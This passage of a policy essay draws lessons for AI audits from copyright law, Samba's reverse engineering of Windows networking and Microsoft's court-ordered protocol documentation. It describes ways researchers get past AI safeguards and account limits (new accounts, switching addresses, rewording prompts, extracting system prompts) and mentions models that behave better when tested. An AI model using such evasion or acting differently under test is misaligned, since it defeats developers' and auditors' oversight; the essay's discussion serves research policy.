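After *Davidson*, a US court might well enforce terms like these against a researcher who clicked to accept them. But a developer rarely needs to go to court, because it can ban the researcher itself. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films. It also added a warning to its terms that trying to violate intellectual property rights could lead to legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees. He had no one to appeal to, whereas Sega had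 to persuade a judge to stop Accolade, and lost on appeal.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

In the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative models. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council wanted it to also cover research on "trustworthiness", which would include discrimination and harmful outputs. They said fear of section 1201 discouraged such research.

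The Register thought the research was valuable and likely noninfringing, but she recommended refusing the exemption because she found that section 1201 was not what was stopping the researchers. She considered each of the three kinds of barrier they had described.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban, or use a colleague's | Most trial courts that have considered the point say that using a valid password is not circumvention, even without permission |
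| Rate limit | Wait longer between requests, or switch internet addresses | The limit does not control access to a work, and waiting is closer to obeying it than to evading it |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Word the request differently, or train the model further | An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through anyway, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

An exemption would therefore have changed nothing, because a developer could still suspend the account of a researcher who had one. The Register also worried that granting it would imply that research without an exemption was illegal, when it probably was not. A Copyright Office official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not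 within the scope of 1201".

NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. Developers often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought that tricking a model into disclosing this text would count as circumvention, so researchers needed protection. Section 1201 fits a system prompt better than it fits a model's refusal to discuss explosives, because the prompt is a piece of writing that the developer has deliberately hidden. The Register was not persuaded, but courts don't have to follow her.

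She also gave weight to the fact that nobody cited a project that researchers had abandoned because of section 1201. In one study, repeated jailbreak attempts on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, led to account suspensions, and the researchers reduced their tests of it. But they did not say that the statute had deterred them, and they reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

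The Register's conclusion about section 1201 looks sound on that evidence. The published studies are weaker evidence about whether researchers are deterred in general, because a project that ended with a closed account, or that a university's lawyers stopped before it started, would seldom produce a paper.

As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register to read the existing security research exemption as covering some of this work, on the theory that a biased output can be a security flaw. The Register declined because that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation, and the researchers had neither. She said she would have significant reservations about an exemption meant mainly for other people's servers.

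In the round now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested and the office will review in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The office has sorted the contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, though its overview does not list them. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Exemptions renewed in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will need a specific case in which section 1201, rather than a developer's terms, stopped the work.

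### Safe harbours

A developer can remove barriers that its own terms create. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise researchers two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers could let an independent body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

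Researchers need both promises. The paper says that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions, and the Register quoted that line as a reason against the exemption. The promise about accounts would probably change more, because banning an account costs a developer almost nothing, while suing an academic would be expensive and embarrassing.

After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety, although the paper describes the scope as somewhat unclear. This protects researchers more against lawsuits than against account closures.

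*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and a larger group, put more emphasis on what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with safe harbours at every major developer, and a shared centre to distribute the reports. The centre addresses a problem that console makers did not have, since a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on others and telling only that company leaves the rest exposed.

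Developers have reasons to hesitate. A researcher testing whether a model can be made to give weapons advice sends much the same messages as someone who wants the advice, and the developer takes a real risk if it must leave the account open while it finds out which one it is dealing with. Testing also uses computing time. The Register cited both abuse and cost in explaining her reservations, and noted that the cost could affect developers' ability to offer free or cheap services. Trade groups that opposed the exemption said that legislators and regulators should settle such questions.

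Advance approval deals with much of this. The developer would know who was testing and could agree a spending limit, and the approving body could withdraw its backing from anyone who misused it. But somebody must decide who counts as a researcher, and established universities would qualify more easily than someone like Southen, who worked without an institution. A good appeals process would serve such people better, but only after a ban had interrupted their work.

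A voluntary safe harbour is also discretionary disclosure, because the developer writes it and can narrow it in the next revision of its terms. Article 8 of the European directive is firmer, since it cancels the contract term whatever the owner prefers. A legislature could likewise cancel terms that forbid good-faith safety testing of hosted models. Researchers would then have a testing right that the developer could not remove by contract, though they would still see only what the API returns.

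## Microsoft Office files and Windows networking: working from undocumented and changing behaviour

People can learn a great deal about a system from its replies alone, given enough time. The programmers of Samba, free software that lets other computers share files with Windows machines, spent years sending messages to Microsoft's servers, recording the replies and writing a server that gave the same ones. Programmers who wanted to read Microsoft Office files had a harder job, because the effect of a file depends on what Word or Excel does with it. Microsoft kept changing the products that both groups were studying.

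### How Samba's programmers learned the protocol

Windows computers open files on an office server through a protocol called SMB. Barry Feigenbaum of IBM invented it in 1983, and several companies, Microsoft most of all, later extended it. Andrew Tridgell wrote Samba to reach his department's Unix server from his desktop computer, and released the first version in January 1992. He learned nearly two years later that it also worked with Windows. Tridgell writes in *Myths About Samba* that Microsoft kept some of its extensions secret, and that its client software often malfunctioned with servers that lacked them.

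Tridgell (2003), in *How Samba was written*, describes four methods for working out how Windows networking behaves. He compares the work to learning French without books or teachers, by sitting in a café and noting what the customers say and what the waiter brings.

1. **Reading.** The team started from public documents, including a 1997 specification written mainly by Microsoft. They were incomplete and in places inaccurate.
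2. **Listening.** A program recorded the traffic between Microsoft's clients and servers, and the programmers matched requests to replies. To learn the error codes they caused errors on purpose, for example by asking for a file that did not exist.
3. **Scanning.** Part of a message might hold a command number with about 64,000 possible values. A program tried them all and noted which ones drew any reply other than "not implemented". For each of those it added blank data one byte at a time until the reply changed, then tried file names and user names until the server accepted the command. Familiar commands then showed what the new one had done, such as changing a file's size.
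4. **Comparing.** Another program sent the same random requests to a Microsoft server and to Samba. When the replies differed, it dropped requests one by one to find the shortest sequence that still produced the difference. A programmer then corrected Samba.

Tridgell dislikes the term "reverse engineering" for this work because he associates it with taking apart a program's code, which he likens to dissecting the waiter. He prefers "network analysis". The team avoided disassembly partly out of legal caution, but its work was still reverse engineering in the broader sense.

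By 2000 the team wanted a nearly perfect imitation of Microsoft's Windows NT server. Companies tested their applications on NT, and the applications often failed on a server that behaved even slightly differently. *Exploring SMB* (Tridgell, 2000) describes three problems that the team tackled with automatic tests.

Windows users saw two wildcards, the characters such as * that stand for unknown text in a file search, but the protocol used five. The official documentation treated the other three as simple equivalents of these two, which Tridgell found to be "completely incorrect" after a few minutes of testing. He wrote a program that created a file with a random name, searched for it with a random pattern and compared the server's answer with the result of his own proposed rule. At first he allowed only the letters a, b and c and one type of wildcard at a time, so that he could see why a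 prediction had failed. After some days he had a rule of about 60 lines of code that matched Windows NT's treatment of each wildcard.

Another problem was working out when NT would let a program open a file that was already open. This depended on factors such as the access each program had requested and whether the file's name ended in ".exe". Tridgell counted 432 combinations, tested every one and put the results in a table. Samba could have used the table, but he couldn't tell from it why NT behaved that way. The team offered a T-shirt for the smallest neat function that would reproduce the results, and Paul Mackerras won with a short piece of logic.

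The last problem was locking, which stops two programs from changing the same part of a file at once. The tests exposed a fault in NT, which sometimes kept a lock after the file was closed. When Tridgell repeated a few operations a hundred times, NT gave the right result only about 20% of the time. He could not fully check Samba's locking against NT until Microsoft fixed the fault.

In 2003 Tridgell put the whole effort at 12 years. Official documentation came later, under a licence that followed a European competition case.

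### What Microsoft published about Office files in 2008

An outside programmer could study Word's files in a similar way, by saving a document, making one word bold, saving it again and comparing the bytes. This shows where Word records bold type, but not how it calculates where a page ends.

In February 2008 Microsoft published specifications for the binary formats that Office had used from 1997 to 2003. The Excel specification was 349 pages long, and readers needed another nine-page document to understand the container that held the data. Joel Spolsky, who had worked on Excel at Microsoft in the early 1990s, wrote in *Why are the Microsoft Office file formats so complicated?* (2008) that a normal programmer would suspect deliberate obfuscation or terrible programming, though he thought both suspicions were wrong.

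Much of the complexity came from making Office run quickly on old computers. Early versions of Excel for Windows had to work in about one megabyte of memory, so the program copied bytes straight from the disk without interpreting them. Word's Fast Save feature usually added the latest changes to the end of a file instead of rewriting it. This cut the time to save a long document from thirty seconds to one, but left deleted text in the file. Microsoft's programmers also assumed that only Word would need to read Word files, and they relied on Windows components that anyone working on another system had to recreate.

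The rest came from the features themselves. Word's "Keep With Next" setting keeps a paragraph on the same page as the one after it. Spolsky estimated that a rival could write the code to read this setting in a minute but might need weeks to change its layout code to apply it. He thought a complete clone of Word and Excel would take thousands of years of programmers' work, and that the specification would save at most a few minutes of reverse engineering.

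The few minutes must be a joke, since even a bare list of record types spares a programmer from discovering them by comparing files. He was also defending former colleagues. But reading a setting is different from acting on it, and publishing a format does little to help with acting on it. He advised programmers to avoid the formats where possible, by having a copy of Office do the conversion or by using a simpler format. Even with the specification published, he advised anyone who had to produce Excel files to save a minimal one from a very old version of Excel, see which records it contained and read only those parts of the specification.

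### Day 60: the date that never existed

Excel stores a date as a number of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1. Day 60 should be 1 March 1900, because 1900 was not a leap year, but Excel shows it as 29 February 1900.

The fault came from Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that Excel had to compete with. In *My First BillG Review*, Spolsky (2006) reports a colleague's guess that Lotus ignored the exception for 1900 to save memory. The program had to fit into 640 kilobytes, and without the exception it could recognise a leap year just by checking that the year's last two binary digits were zero. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* also says the assumption made leap years easier for Lotus to handle. Microsoft copied the assumption so that worksheets could move between the two programs.

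A rival that opens Excel files has to choose a calendar. The table shows what the same stored number means under three of them.

| Stored number | Excel | Correct calendar, day 1 = 1 January 1900 | Correct calendar, day 1 = 31 December 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January 1900 | 1 January 1900 | 31 December 1899 |
| 59 | 28 February 1900 | 28 February 1900 | 27 February 1900 |
| 60 | 29 February 1900 (no such day) | 1 March 1900 | 28 February 1900 |
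| 61 | 1 March 1900 | 2 March 1900 | 1 March 1900 |
| 38884 | 16 June 2006 | 17 June 2006 | 16 June 2006 |

The obvious correct calendar, in the third column, is the worst choice because it gets nearly every date in a real worksheet wrong by a day. A rival can copy Excel exactly, including the false day, or it can start one day earlier, as in the last column, and differ from Excel only in January and February 1900. Microsoft's own Basic programming language uses the earlier start. LibreOffice's free spreadsheet, Calc, also differs from Excel only before 1 March 1900, and when a user reported the difference, a LibreOffice developer replied that it was not a bug in Calc.

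Microsoft has the same choice and sensibly leaves the fault alone, so every rival has to accommodate it. Correcting the fault would shift almost all dates in existing worksheets by a day and break compatibility with other programs that use the same numbers. The uncorrected fault makes Excel give the wrong day of the week for dates before March 1900, which few people use. For example, Excel shows 1 January 1900 as a Sunday, but it was a Monday.

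A second complication is that the first Excel, for the Macintosh, counted dates from 1904. The specification explains the record for this only as indicating whether "the 1904 date system is used". A programmer who does not know what that means will misread the dates in some files by about four years.

### A standard that referred back to Word 97

Microsoft's later formats, including .docx, belong to a family called Office Open XML (OOXML), which became an international standard. The documents that define .docx run to over six thousand pages, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. FOSS Force (2026), a news site that supports free software, argues that the standard is so large that it is virtually impossible for outsiders to implement correctly. Length alone is weak evidence that Microsoft acted in bad faith, since Spolsky's account suggests that any full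 description of Office would be very long.

A better criticism concerned settings such as "useWord97LineBreakRules", which tells a program to break lines the way Word 97 did. In Microsoft's *Specifying the document settings*, a reader relayed the complaint that the specification named this setting without explaining the rules, so nobody outside Microsoft knew them. A programmer would have had to experiment with a copy of Word 97. Denmark's comments on the draft standard raised several such settings, and people were discussing the responses on a Microsoft blog by January 2008.

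Supporters of the settings argued that old documents would otherwise lose their layout. Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist, thought Microsoft should translate old documents into the ordinary features of the new standard and extend the standard where those features were not enough. That would have given the work to the only company that already knew the old rules.

Microsoft now publishes separate notes on how Office implements the standard, and acknowledges in them that products "often vary from or extend standards". OOXML also has three mutually incompatible versions, according to Interoperable Europe's *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML*.

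An AI developer's safety report can have the same weakness as the Word 97 setting. If it says that a new model refuses dangerous requests about as reliably as the previous model, outsiders can check this only while they can still query that previous model.

### The AARD code: incompatibility on purpose

Most of these difficulties were side effects of decisions Microsoft made for other reasons, but the AARD code, named after initials found inside it, was an exception. Windows 3.1 ran on top of DOS. Microsoft sold MS-DOS, and Digital Research sold a compatible rival, DR DOS. In December 1991 Microsoft sent a late test version of Windows 3.1 to more than 12,000 sites. Testers who ran it on DR DOS saw a "non-fatal error" message with instructions to contact Microsoft support.

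*Examining the Windows AARD Detection Code* (Schulman, 1993) found that no error had occurred. The AARD code examined DOS's internal data, and the result usually depended on the form in which DOS stored one memory address. PCs of the time could write the same address in several equivalent ways. MS-DOS used a form that passed the test, and DR DOS did not. When Schulman changed the address in MS-DOS to an equivalent form, Windows ran exactly as before. Only the results of the AARD code and his own copy of its tests changed, so the code was checking for something that Windows did not need.

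Microsoft had encrypted much of the code and added instructions to defeat the tools programmers use to examine software. Even so, Geoff Chappell says in *The AARD Code* (1999) that he worked out the tests within a day in April 1992. He also discloses that he later did paid work connected with the lawsuit against Microsoft. The finished Windows 3.1 still contained and ran the code, but with the message switched off.

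In a letter printed in the Dr. Dobb's article *Microsoft Answer to AARD*, Microsoft vice president Brad Silverberg denied any deliberate incompatibility. He said Microsoft had not tested Windows on imitations of MS-DOS and had considered warning people who used them. He said the message was worded to make testers call, so that Microsoft could learn whether its detection worked, and that the detection code was hidden so that imitators could not get around it. Schulman answered that if Windows had special needs, Microsoft should publish them and let rivals meet them.

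Silverberg's explanation became harder to believe when Caldera, which had bought DR DOS, sued and obtained Microsoft's internal emails. In one, Silverberg had written that the user was supposed to "feel uncomfortable", blame DR DOS for any bugs and buy MS-DOS. In *Caldera, Inc. v Microsoft Corp*, Judge Benson (1999) accepted that Microsoft might have had a legitimate reason for the code. But he let the claim go forward because a reasonable jury could conclude that the code's purpose was to make DR DOS look incompatible. No jury decided the claim, because Microsoft settled for $280 million in January 2000, according to its later court filing (Microsoft, 2009).

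In the same lawsuit, Caldera made a more doubtful allegation, that Microsoft had deliberately created an incompatibility between Windows 3.1 and DR DOS. DR DOS set a processor flag to one while Windows 3.1 expected zero, which caused a malfunction. Digital Research fixed it by changing two bytes shortly after Windows 3.1 went on sale. Microsoft had known about the problem and considered a fix, but said that checking that the fix was safe would have taken too much testing. Such mismatches are common when two companies change complicated products separately. This one reached customers because Microsoft had excluded makers of rival operating systems from its test programme in July 1991. Benson held that Microsoft had no general duty to show rivals an unreleased product, although a jury could treat the exclusion as part of a wider plan.

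One way to tell ordinary change from obstruction is to ask whether the change does anything besides hinder competitors. Fast Save made Word harder to imitate, but it also saved users half a minute at a time. Schulman could find nothing useful that the AARD message did for Windows. He did not habitually criticize Microsoft over compatibility, and noted that it sometimes went to extremes to stay compatible even with competitors' mistakes.

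Taking the code apart showed what it did, but Schulman admitted that he could not establish its purpose that way. The emails, which came out only through a lawsuit, were much better evidence of purpose. An auditor who finds that a model behaves better when it is being tested would have the same problem. White-box access might reveal how the model recognises a test, but the auditor would need training records and internal messages to find out whether anyone intended this.

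### Twelve years of work and a model that lasts months

OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, so Samba's 12 years are longer than the history of GPT models. Leading developers now replace their models every few months, sometimes sooner. An auditor working at Samba's pace would finish long after everyone had stopped using the model.

Samba's programmers had to keep up with changes too, but much of what they had learned stayed valid because Microsoft had to preserve compatibility. It could not freely drop old commands while customers' existing machines still used them, just as it cannot correct day 60. Old Office files also stayed in use, so knowing how to read them remained useful. Developers of frontier models have less reason to preserve old behaviour. A new round of training can change a model's answers to almost any question, and its purpose is often to remove old faults.

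Samba's team could also run a Windows server on its own premises, test it as often as it liked and keep it after Microsoft had released newer versions. Someone who audits a model through an API can do none of these things. A developer could partly make up for this by keeping the audited checkpoint available for an agreed period, so that others could repeat the tests. This would tie up some computing capacity but would not require releasing the weights.

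NT mostly responded the same way to the same request, and the lock it released only some of the time was an exception. A model's answers normally vary, because developers usually have it choose its words partly at random. An auditor can ask the same question many times and report how often the model fails, as Tridgell did with the lock, but rare failures take many attempts to detect. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts will miss it about nine times out of ten.

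Samba's comparison method transfers better to AI audits. An auditor could send the same questions to the last audited version of a model and to its replacement, then concentrate on the answers that changed. This would not show that either version was safe, but the auditor would not have to start from nothing with every release. The technique of removing requests one by one also works on prompts. If a long message gets past a safeguard, cutting it down to the shortest version that still works can show the developer what needs fixing.

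Samba's tests were free for anyone to use, and companies that built SMB products met regularly to try their products against one another. A test written once could therefore catch the same fault in later versions and in other companies' products. Auditors could also share tests and run them on the day a new model appears. They would have to keep some tests secret, though, because an AI developer could train a model on published audit questions and get a better report without making the model any safer. Microsoft had little to gain from making NT do well only on Samba's tests.

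## Microsoft's protocols: documentation ordered by courts and regulators

In November 2002, after Samba's programmers had spent more than a decade reverse engineering Windows networking, a US court ordered Microsoft to make its protocols available to other companies. In March 2004 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, issued a similar order. Documenting the protocols for outsiders was a large job that Microsoft did badly for years, and the US authorities did not accept the documents until April 2011.

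### The US judgment and its Technical Committee

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Microsoft over its monopoly in desktop operating systems and won much of their case. Microsoft negotiated a remedy with the department and some of the states, and it became the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002). Section III.E required Microsoft to license the protocols that a Windows desktop computer uses to communicate with Microsoft's server software. Microsoft had to offer reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to anyone who wanted to interoperate with Windows. It could withhold details, such as encryption keys, whose release would compromise the security of particular installations. Everyone involved expected the documentation by February 2003.

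The judgment also set up a Technical Committee of three software experts to monitor Microsoft. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Candidates could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year, and members could not do such work for two years after leaving. Microsoft paid the committee's costs and gave it a permanent office at the company's headquarters. Members could interview employees, copy documents and study source code.

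In exchange, the committee's members could make no public statements about their work and could not testify in court. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months, but the plaintiffs could not use their findings as evidence against Microsoft. The committee had little formal power, but the plaintiffs could ask the court for new orders. From 2003, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly also required both sides to file regular public progress reports, which eventually included counts of the errors the committee had found.

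### Testing the documents by building from them

Microsoft revised its documentation throughout 2004, but the plaintiffs still doubted that a licensee could build anything from it. In January 2005 the two sides agreed to test it. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments*, one of a long series under that title in which each side wrote its own part, describes the plan. The committee would hire up to twenty more engineers, at Microsoft's expense, to write a prototype for every task that the licences covered. The prototypes would be used only to find where the documents were wrong or incomplete.

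At first the engineers worked only from the documents and the sources cited in them, although the committee had a right to see Microsoft's source code. This put them in the same position as a paying licensee or the builders in a clean room.

As a second check, Microsoft itself was to write parsers (programs that decode network messages) from the documentation and compare their output with real traffic. By October 2005 this project was running late, and the plaintiffs had little confidence in the new target date of October 2006.

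The prototypes produced results much sooner. Between March and September 2005 the committee reported more than 550 errors and questions to Microsoft, and about 350 were still open at the end of that period, according to the US Department of Justice's report of October 2005. Microsoft had promised to respond within 7, 17 or 32 days, depending on how serious the problem was, and had met every deadline since they took effect in July. But the deadlines applied only to its first response. By February 2006 more than 700 items were open.

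The two sides then agreed on a stricter rule. If an error blocked the engineers' work and they could not readily resolve it from source code or public information, Microsoft had 60 days to fix it to the committee's satisfaction. The committee reviewed the first 58 fixes Microsoft proposed under this rule and found that only five fully solved the problem.

### The rewrite and the extensions to 2011

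Microsoft asked Robert Muglia, one of its most senior executives, to find out what was going wrong. He concluded that correcting errors one by one was unlikely to produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future. Under the new plan, described in the US Department of Justice's report of May 2006, Microsoft would agree with the committee on what each document had to contain and then rewrite much of the documentation. Microsoft had recently made such an agreement with the expert monitoring it for the European Commission. The committee had reviewed two documents written under that agreement, and they resolved most of the critical errors it had found in the old versions.

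In the same report, Microsoft said the trouble arose partly because it was documenting old technology after the fact, often when the engineers responsible had moved to other work or left the company. It planned to document new protocols while developing them.

Microsoft agreed to a two-year extension of the protocol provisions, which were due to expire in November 2007. It also agreed to waive licensees' royalties until the plaintiffs judged the documents substantially complete, so it lost royalty income for as long as they were unfinished.

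In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other provisions to match. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2008), she wrote that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with Section III.E. She held Microsoft responsible for the delay because it could have written adequate documents from the start if it had devoted enough resources to them. Microsoft had said in 2006 that it had always complied, and that thousands of pages of technical documentation naturally improve with use. Kollar-Kotelly also called Microsoft "overwhelmingly cooperative", which is compatible with her finding on compliance because a company can cooperate while its documents remain unusable.

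A final extension, agreed in April 2009, moved the end date to May 2011. The US Department of Justice reported that month that the documentation ran to nearly 30,000 pages and that more than 600 employees and contractors were working on it. The committee had moved its engineers from writing prototypes to reading the documentation closely, and they were finding errors faster.

| Date | Committee's errors still open | Circumstances |
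|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2005 | About 350 | Seven months into the prototype project |
| 1 February 2006 | More than 700 | Just after Microsoft offered its source code |
| 8 May 2006 | 414 | Microsoft had found another 87 itself |
| 31 December 2010 | 6,018 | The day before the committee stopped submitting errors |
| 17 March 2011 | 530 | After ten weeks of intensive repairs |
| 15 April 2011 | 216 | A month before the judgment expired |

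The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two include errors whose corrections the two sides had agreed on but not yet published, while those from December 2010 onwards exclude them. Even so, the highest count by far came near the end, when the documents were much better than in 2005. The number of open errors depends on how hard people look for them as well as on how many exist.

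In the US Department of Justice's final report of April 2011, the plaintiffs judged the documents complete and good enough for other companies to use. The committee was still correcting one set of documents, which it had taken over from Microsoft to save time. The judgment expired on 12 May 2011.

### The European order and its penalties

On 24 March 2004, the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by tying its media player to Windows and by refusing to supply the information that rival work group servers needed to work with Windows. Work group servers handle file sharing, printing and sign-ins for an office. The Commission ordered Microsoft to provide complete and accurate interface documentation on reasonable terms.

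In July 2005 the Commission created the post of monitoring trustee to supervise compliance. In October it appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer expert, from three candidates that Microsoft had nominated, according to the timeline in Reuters' *VARIOUS* (2006). Barrett tried to use the documentation and, although Microsoft had nominated him, reported that programmers could not build software from it. In November the Commission warned Microsoft of possible fines of up to €2 million a day, and in December it began formal proceedings.

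| Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2004 | €497 million | The original abuse |
| 12 July 2006 | €280.5 million | Inadequate documentation from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006: €1.5 million a day for 187 days |
| 27 February 2008 | €899 million, later reduced to €860 million | Unreasonable prices for the documentation before 22 October 2007 |

Intellectual Property Watch (2006) reported that the 2006 penalty was the EU's first for disobeying an antitrust decision. The largest penalty was for the prices Microsoft charged for the information. Microsoft at first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information alone, with patents costing extra. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, said that such a price "effectively rendered the offer of the information pointless" (Out-Law News).

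### Microsoft's objections

In Microsoft's *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), its general counsel, Brad Smith, said no fine was appropriate given the "lack of clarity" in the Commission's original decision and the company's two years of good-faith efforts. According to Silicon Republic, the Commission replied that the obligations were clear.

Microsoft's objection to the wording was reasonable, because "complete and accurate" does not specify how much detail a document needs. In the US, the documents improved substantially only after the two sides had agreed on what each one should contain. But the daily fines began in mid-December 2005, when Microsoft already had Barrett's criticisms, so vagueness is a poor excuse for the months the fines covered.

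Microsoft's other main argument was that the protocols were trade secrets and that having to share them would reduce its incentive to innovate. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected this on 17 September 2007. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the information deserved as much protection as intellectual property, but upheld the order because rivals could not stay in the market without the information and Microsoft had not shown that disclosure would significantly harm its incentives. An interface specification also does not reveal how Microsoft wrote its own code.

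The court held that the Commission had no authority to give a trustee his own right of access to Microsoft's staff, documents and source code, or to make Microsoft pay all his costs. Crowell & Moring's *Record Fine (EUR 899 million) Imposed on Microsoft Today* describes the court's changes to the decision as minor, but this one matters a good deal for audits. The US committee had both the access and the funding, but Microsoft had consented to them.

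In June 2012 the General Court upheld the penalty over prices. It rejected Microsoft's argument that the Commission should have defined a reasonable price before imposing a penalty. But it reduced the penalty by €39 million because the Commission had for a time allowed Microsoft to restrict the distribution of open-source products based on the information.

### Why source code was not enough

On 25 January 2006, while daily fines were accumulating, Microsoft offered to license some of its Windows source code to competitors. The offer seemed generous because source code specifies everything the computer will do.

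The US plaintiffs welcomed the offer as a supplement. They kept working on the documents because, according to the US Department of Justice's February 2006 report, the code would not by itself "readily supply every answer". The Commission did not accept the code as a substitute either. Its order required documentation, and the penalty it imposed in July covered nearly five months after the offer.

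Source code shows how one version of a program works, but not which behaviour other machines rely on and which details Microsoft could change at any time. A rival who receives only the code has to work out the specification from it, which is the job the Commission had given to Microsoft. Reading the code also exposes the rival to the accusation of copying that Compaq's clean room was meant to prevent. The risk is greater for a free software project such as Samba, because anyone can compare its published code with Microsoft's.

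Licensees showed little interest in the code. In April 2011, only six of the 49 companies with licences under the US programme had access to it. By then, people had downloaded the protocol documents more than 574,000 times.

### What Samba got for €10,000

In October 2007, a month after losing in court, Microsoft agreed new terms with the Commission. Competitors could buy the information for a single payment of €10,000, and a patent licence would cost 0.4% of sales. FFII, a group that campaigns against software patents, objected in *EU tells open source to start paying MS patent tax* (2007) that such patent licences shut out open-source businesses. A royalty on sales hardly works for free software, which anyone may copy and give away.

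Samba took the information without the patent licence. Samba (2007) announced that the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation, a non-profit, signed an agreement with Microsoft on 20 December 2007 on behalf of free software projects. Andrew Tridgell led the negotiations. The foundation received the documentation for Microsoft's work group server protocols for a fee of €10,000, with no royalties. *Samba Project to provide Windows protocol access to all open source developers* reports that Samba paid the fee and that other developers could join as sub-licensees, although eWeek's *Samba Gains Legal Access to Microsoft Network File Protocols* implies that each developer would have to pay it.

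Developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish the source code they wrote using them. Microsoft also had to list the patents that might apply. Jeremy Allison, one of Samba's lead programmers, did not believe Samba infringed any of them, and said the list would help the team avoid infringing them in future.

The confidentiality soon mattered much less. In February 2008 Microsoft put its protocol documentation on its website, free of charge.

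### Which pressures worked, and how long they took

The duty to disclose achieved little by itself, since Microsoft had been under it for two years when the plaintiffs decided they needed prototypes. Testing exposed faults in the documents, but neither testing nor deadlines that Microsoft could meet just by replying got those faults fixed. The documents began to improve in the spring of 2006. By then, Microsoft had to satisfy the committee within 60 days in the US and was running up a fine of €1.5 million a day in Europe.

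It is hard to tell whether US or European pressure had more effect, because much of the technology was the same in both programmes and the US rewrite built on the European one. Kollar-Kotelly wrote that Microsoft had proposed its plan under mounting pressure from the plaintiffs and the court. But Barrett, on the European side, had no large team of engineers, and the US side had no daily fines, so each side probably benefited from what the other had.

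In the US, the documents were eight years late. In Europe, Microsoft took three years and seven months to comply with the 2004 decision, and litigation over its prices lasted until 2012. Sun Microsystems filed the complaint that started the European case in December 1998, nine years before Samba received the documents. Tridgell's team had needed about 12 years to reach a similar point by observation, so the legal route was only somewhat faster, but it produced more complete documentation and required Microsoft to keep it up to date.

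It is less certain whether the documents restored competition. Kollar-Kotelly wrote in 2008 that she could not know what effect they would have on the market. By 2011 Microsoft knew of 24 licensees selling products.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The EU has since tried to settle the details of such duties sooner. Its Digital Markets Act places standing obligations on very large technology companies, or "gatekeepers". Under Article 6(7), Apple must give other companies free and effective interoperability with hardware and software features that its iPhone and iPad operating systems control.

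The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) announces two decisions, adopted on 19 March 2025, that specify what this means in practice. They were the first of their kind under the Act. One covers nine iPhone features used with connected devices, such as showing notifications on another company's smartwatch. The other regulates how Apple handles developers' requests for access to further features. A Commission page links to a tracker of requests made since 20 May 2025, but the tracker includes only those that the developers agreed to make public.

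Neither decision imposed a fine. The Commission opened the proceedings in September 2024 and finished them in six months, whereas Microsoft was still disputing what its order meant more than two years after receiving it. Because the measures are already detailed, Apple will find it harder to argue that they are vague if the Commission later accuses it of disobeying them.

Apple objected that the decisions would burden it with red tape, slow its work in Europe and force it to give new features to competitors for free. It also argued that outside companies could use the access to obtain sensitive data from people's phones. The privacy objection deserves more weight than the complaint about free features, because a smartwatch that displays notifications can read private messages. But Apple's own watch handles the same messages, so the concern is a better reason for putting security conditions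 on access than for refusing it.

In 2025 Apple asked the General Court to annul the decisions. On 8 July 2026, in a different case, the court upheld the Commission's 2023 decision to designate Apple as a gatekeeper for the App Store and the iPhone operating system, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple could appeal on points of law. The ruling keeps the general duty in force but does not decide whether the Commission's detailed measures are lawful.

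The Commission has also issued a specification decision on how Google must open Android to AI services. Like the Apple decisions, it is about making products work together and does not give anyone a right to audit a model.

### A tester who can reject the documents

An auditor who receives a developer's safety documents needs the power to declare them inadequate, and that finding must have consequences. The Technical Committee could not punish Microsoft, but a serious error in the documentation stayed open until the committee was satisfied. The committee's advice also helped the plaintiffs decide when Microsoft could charge royalties again and when the judgment could end. An audit agreement could likewise bar a developer from announcing that an audit is complete while the auditor's requests remain open.

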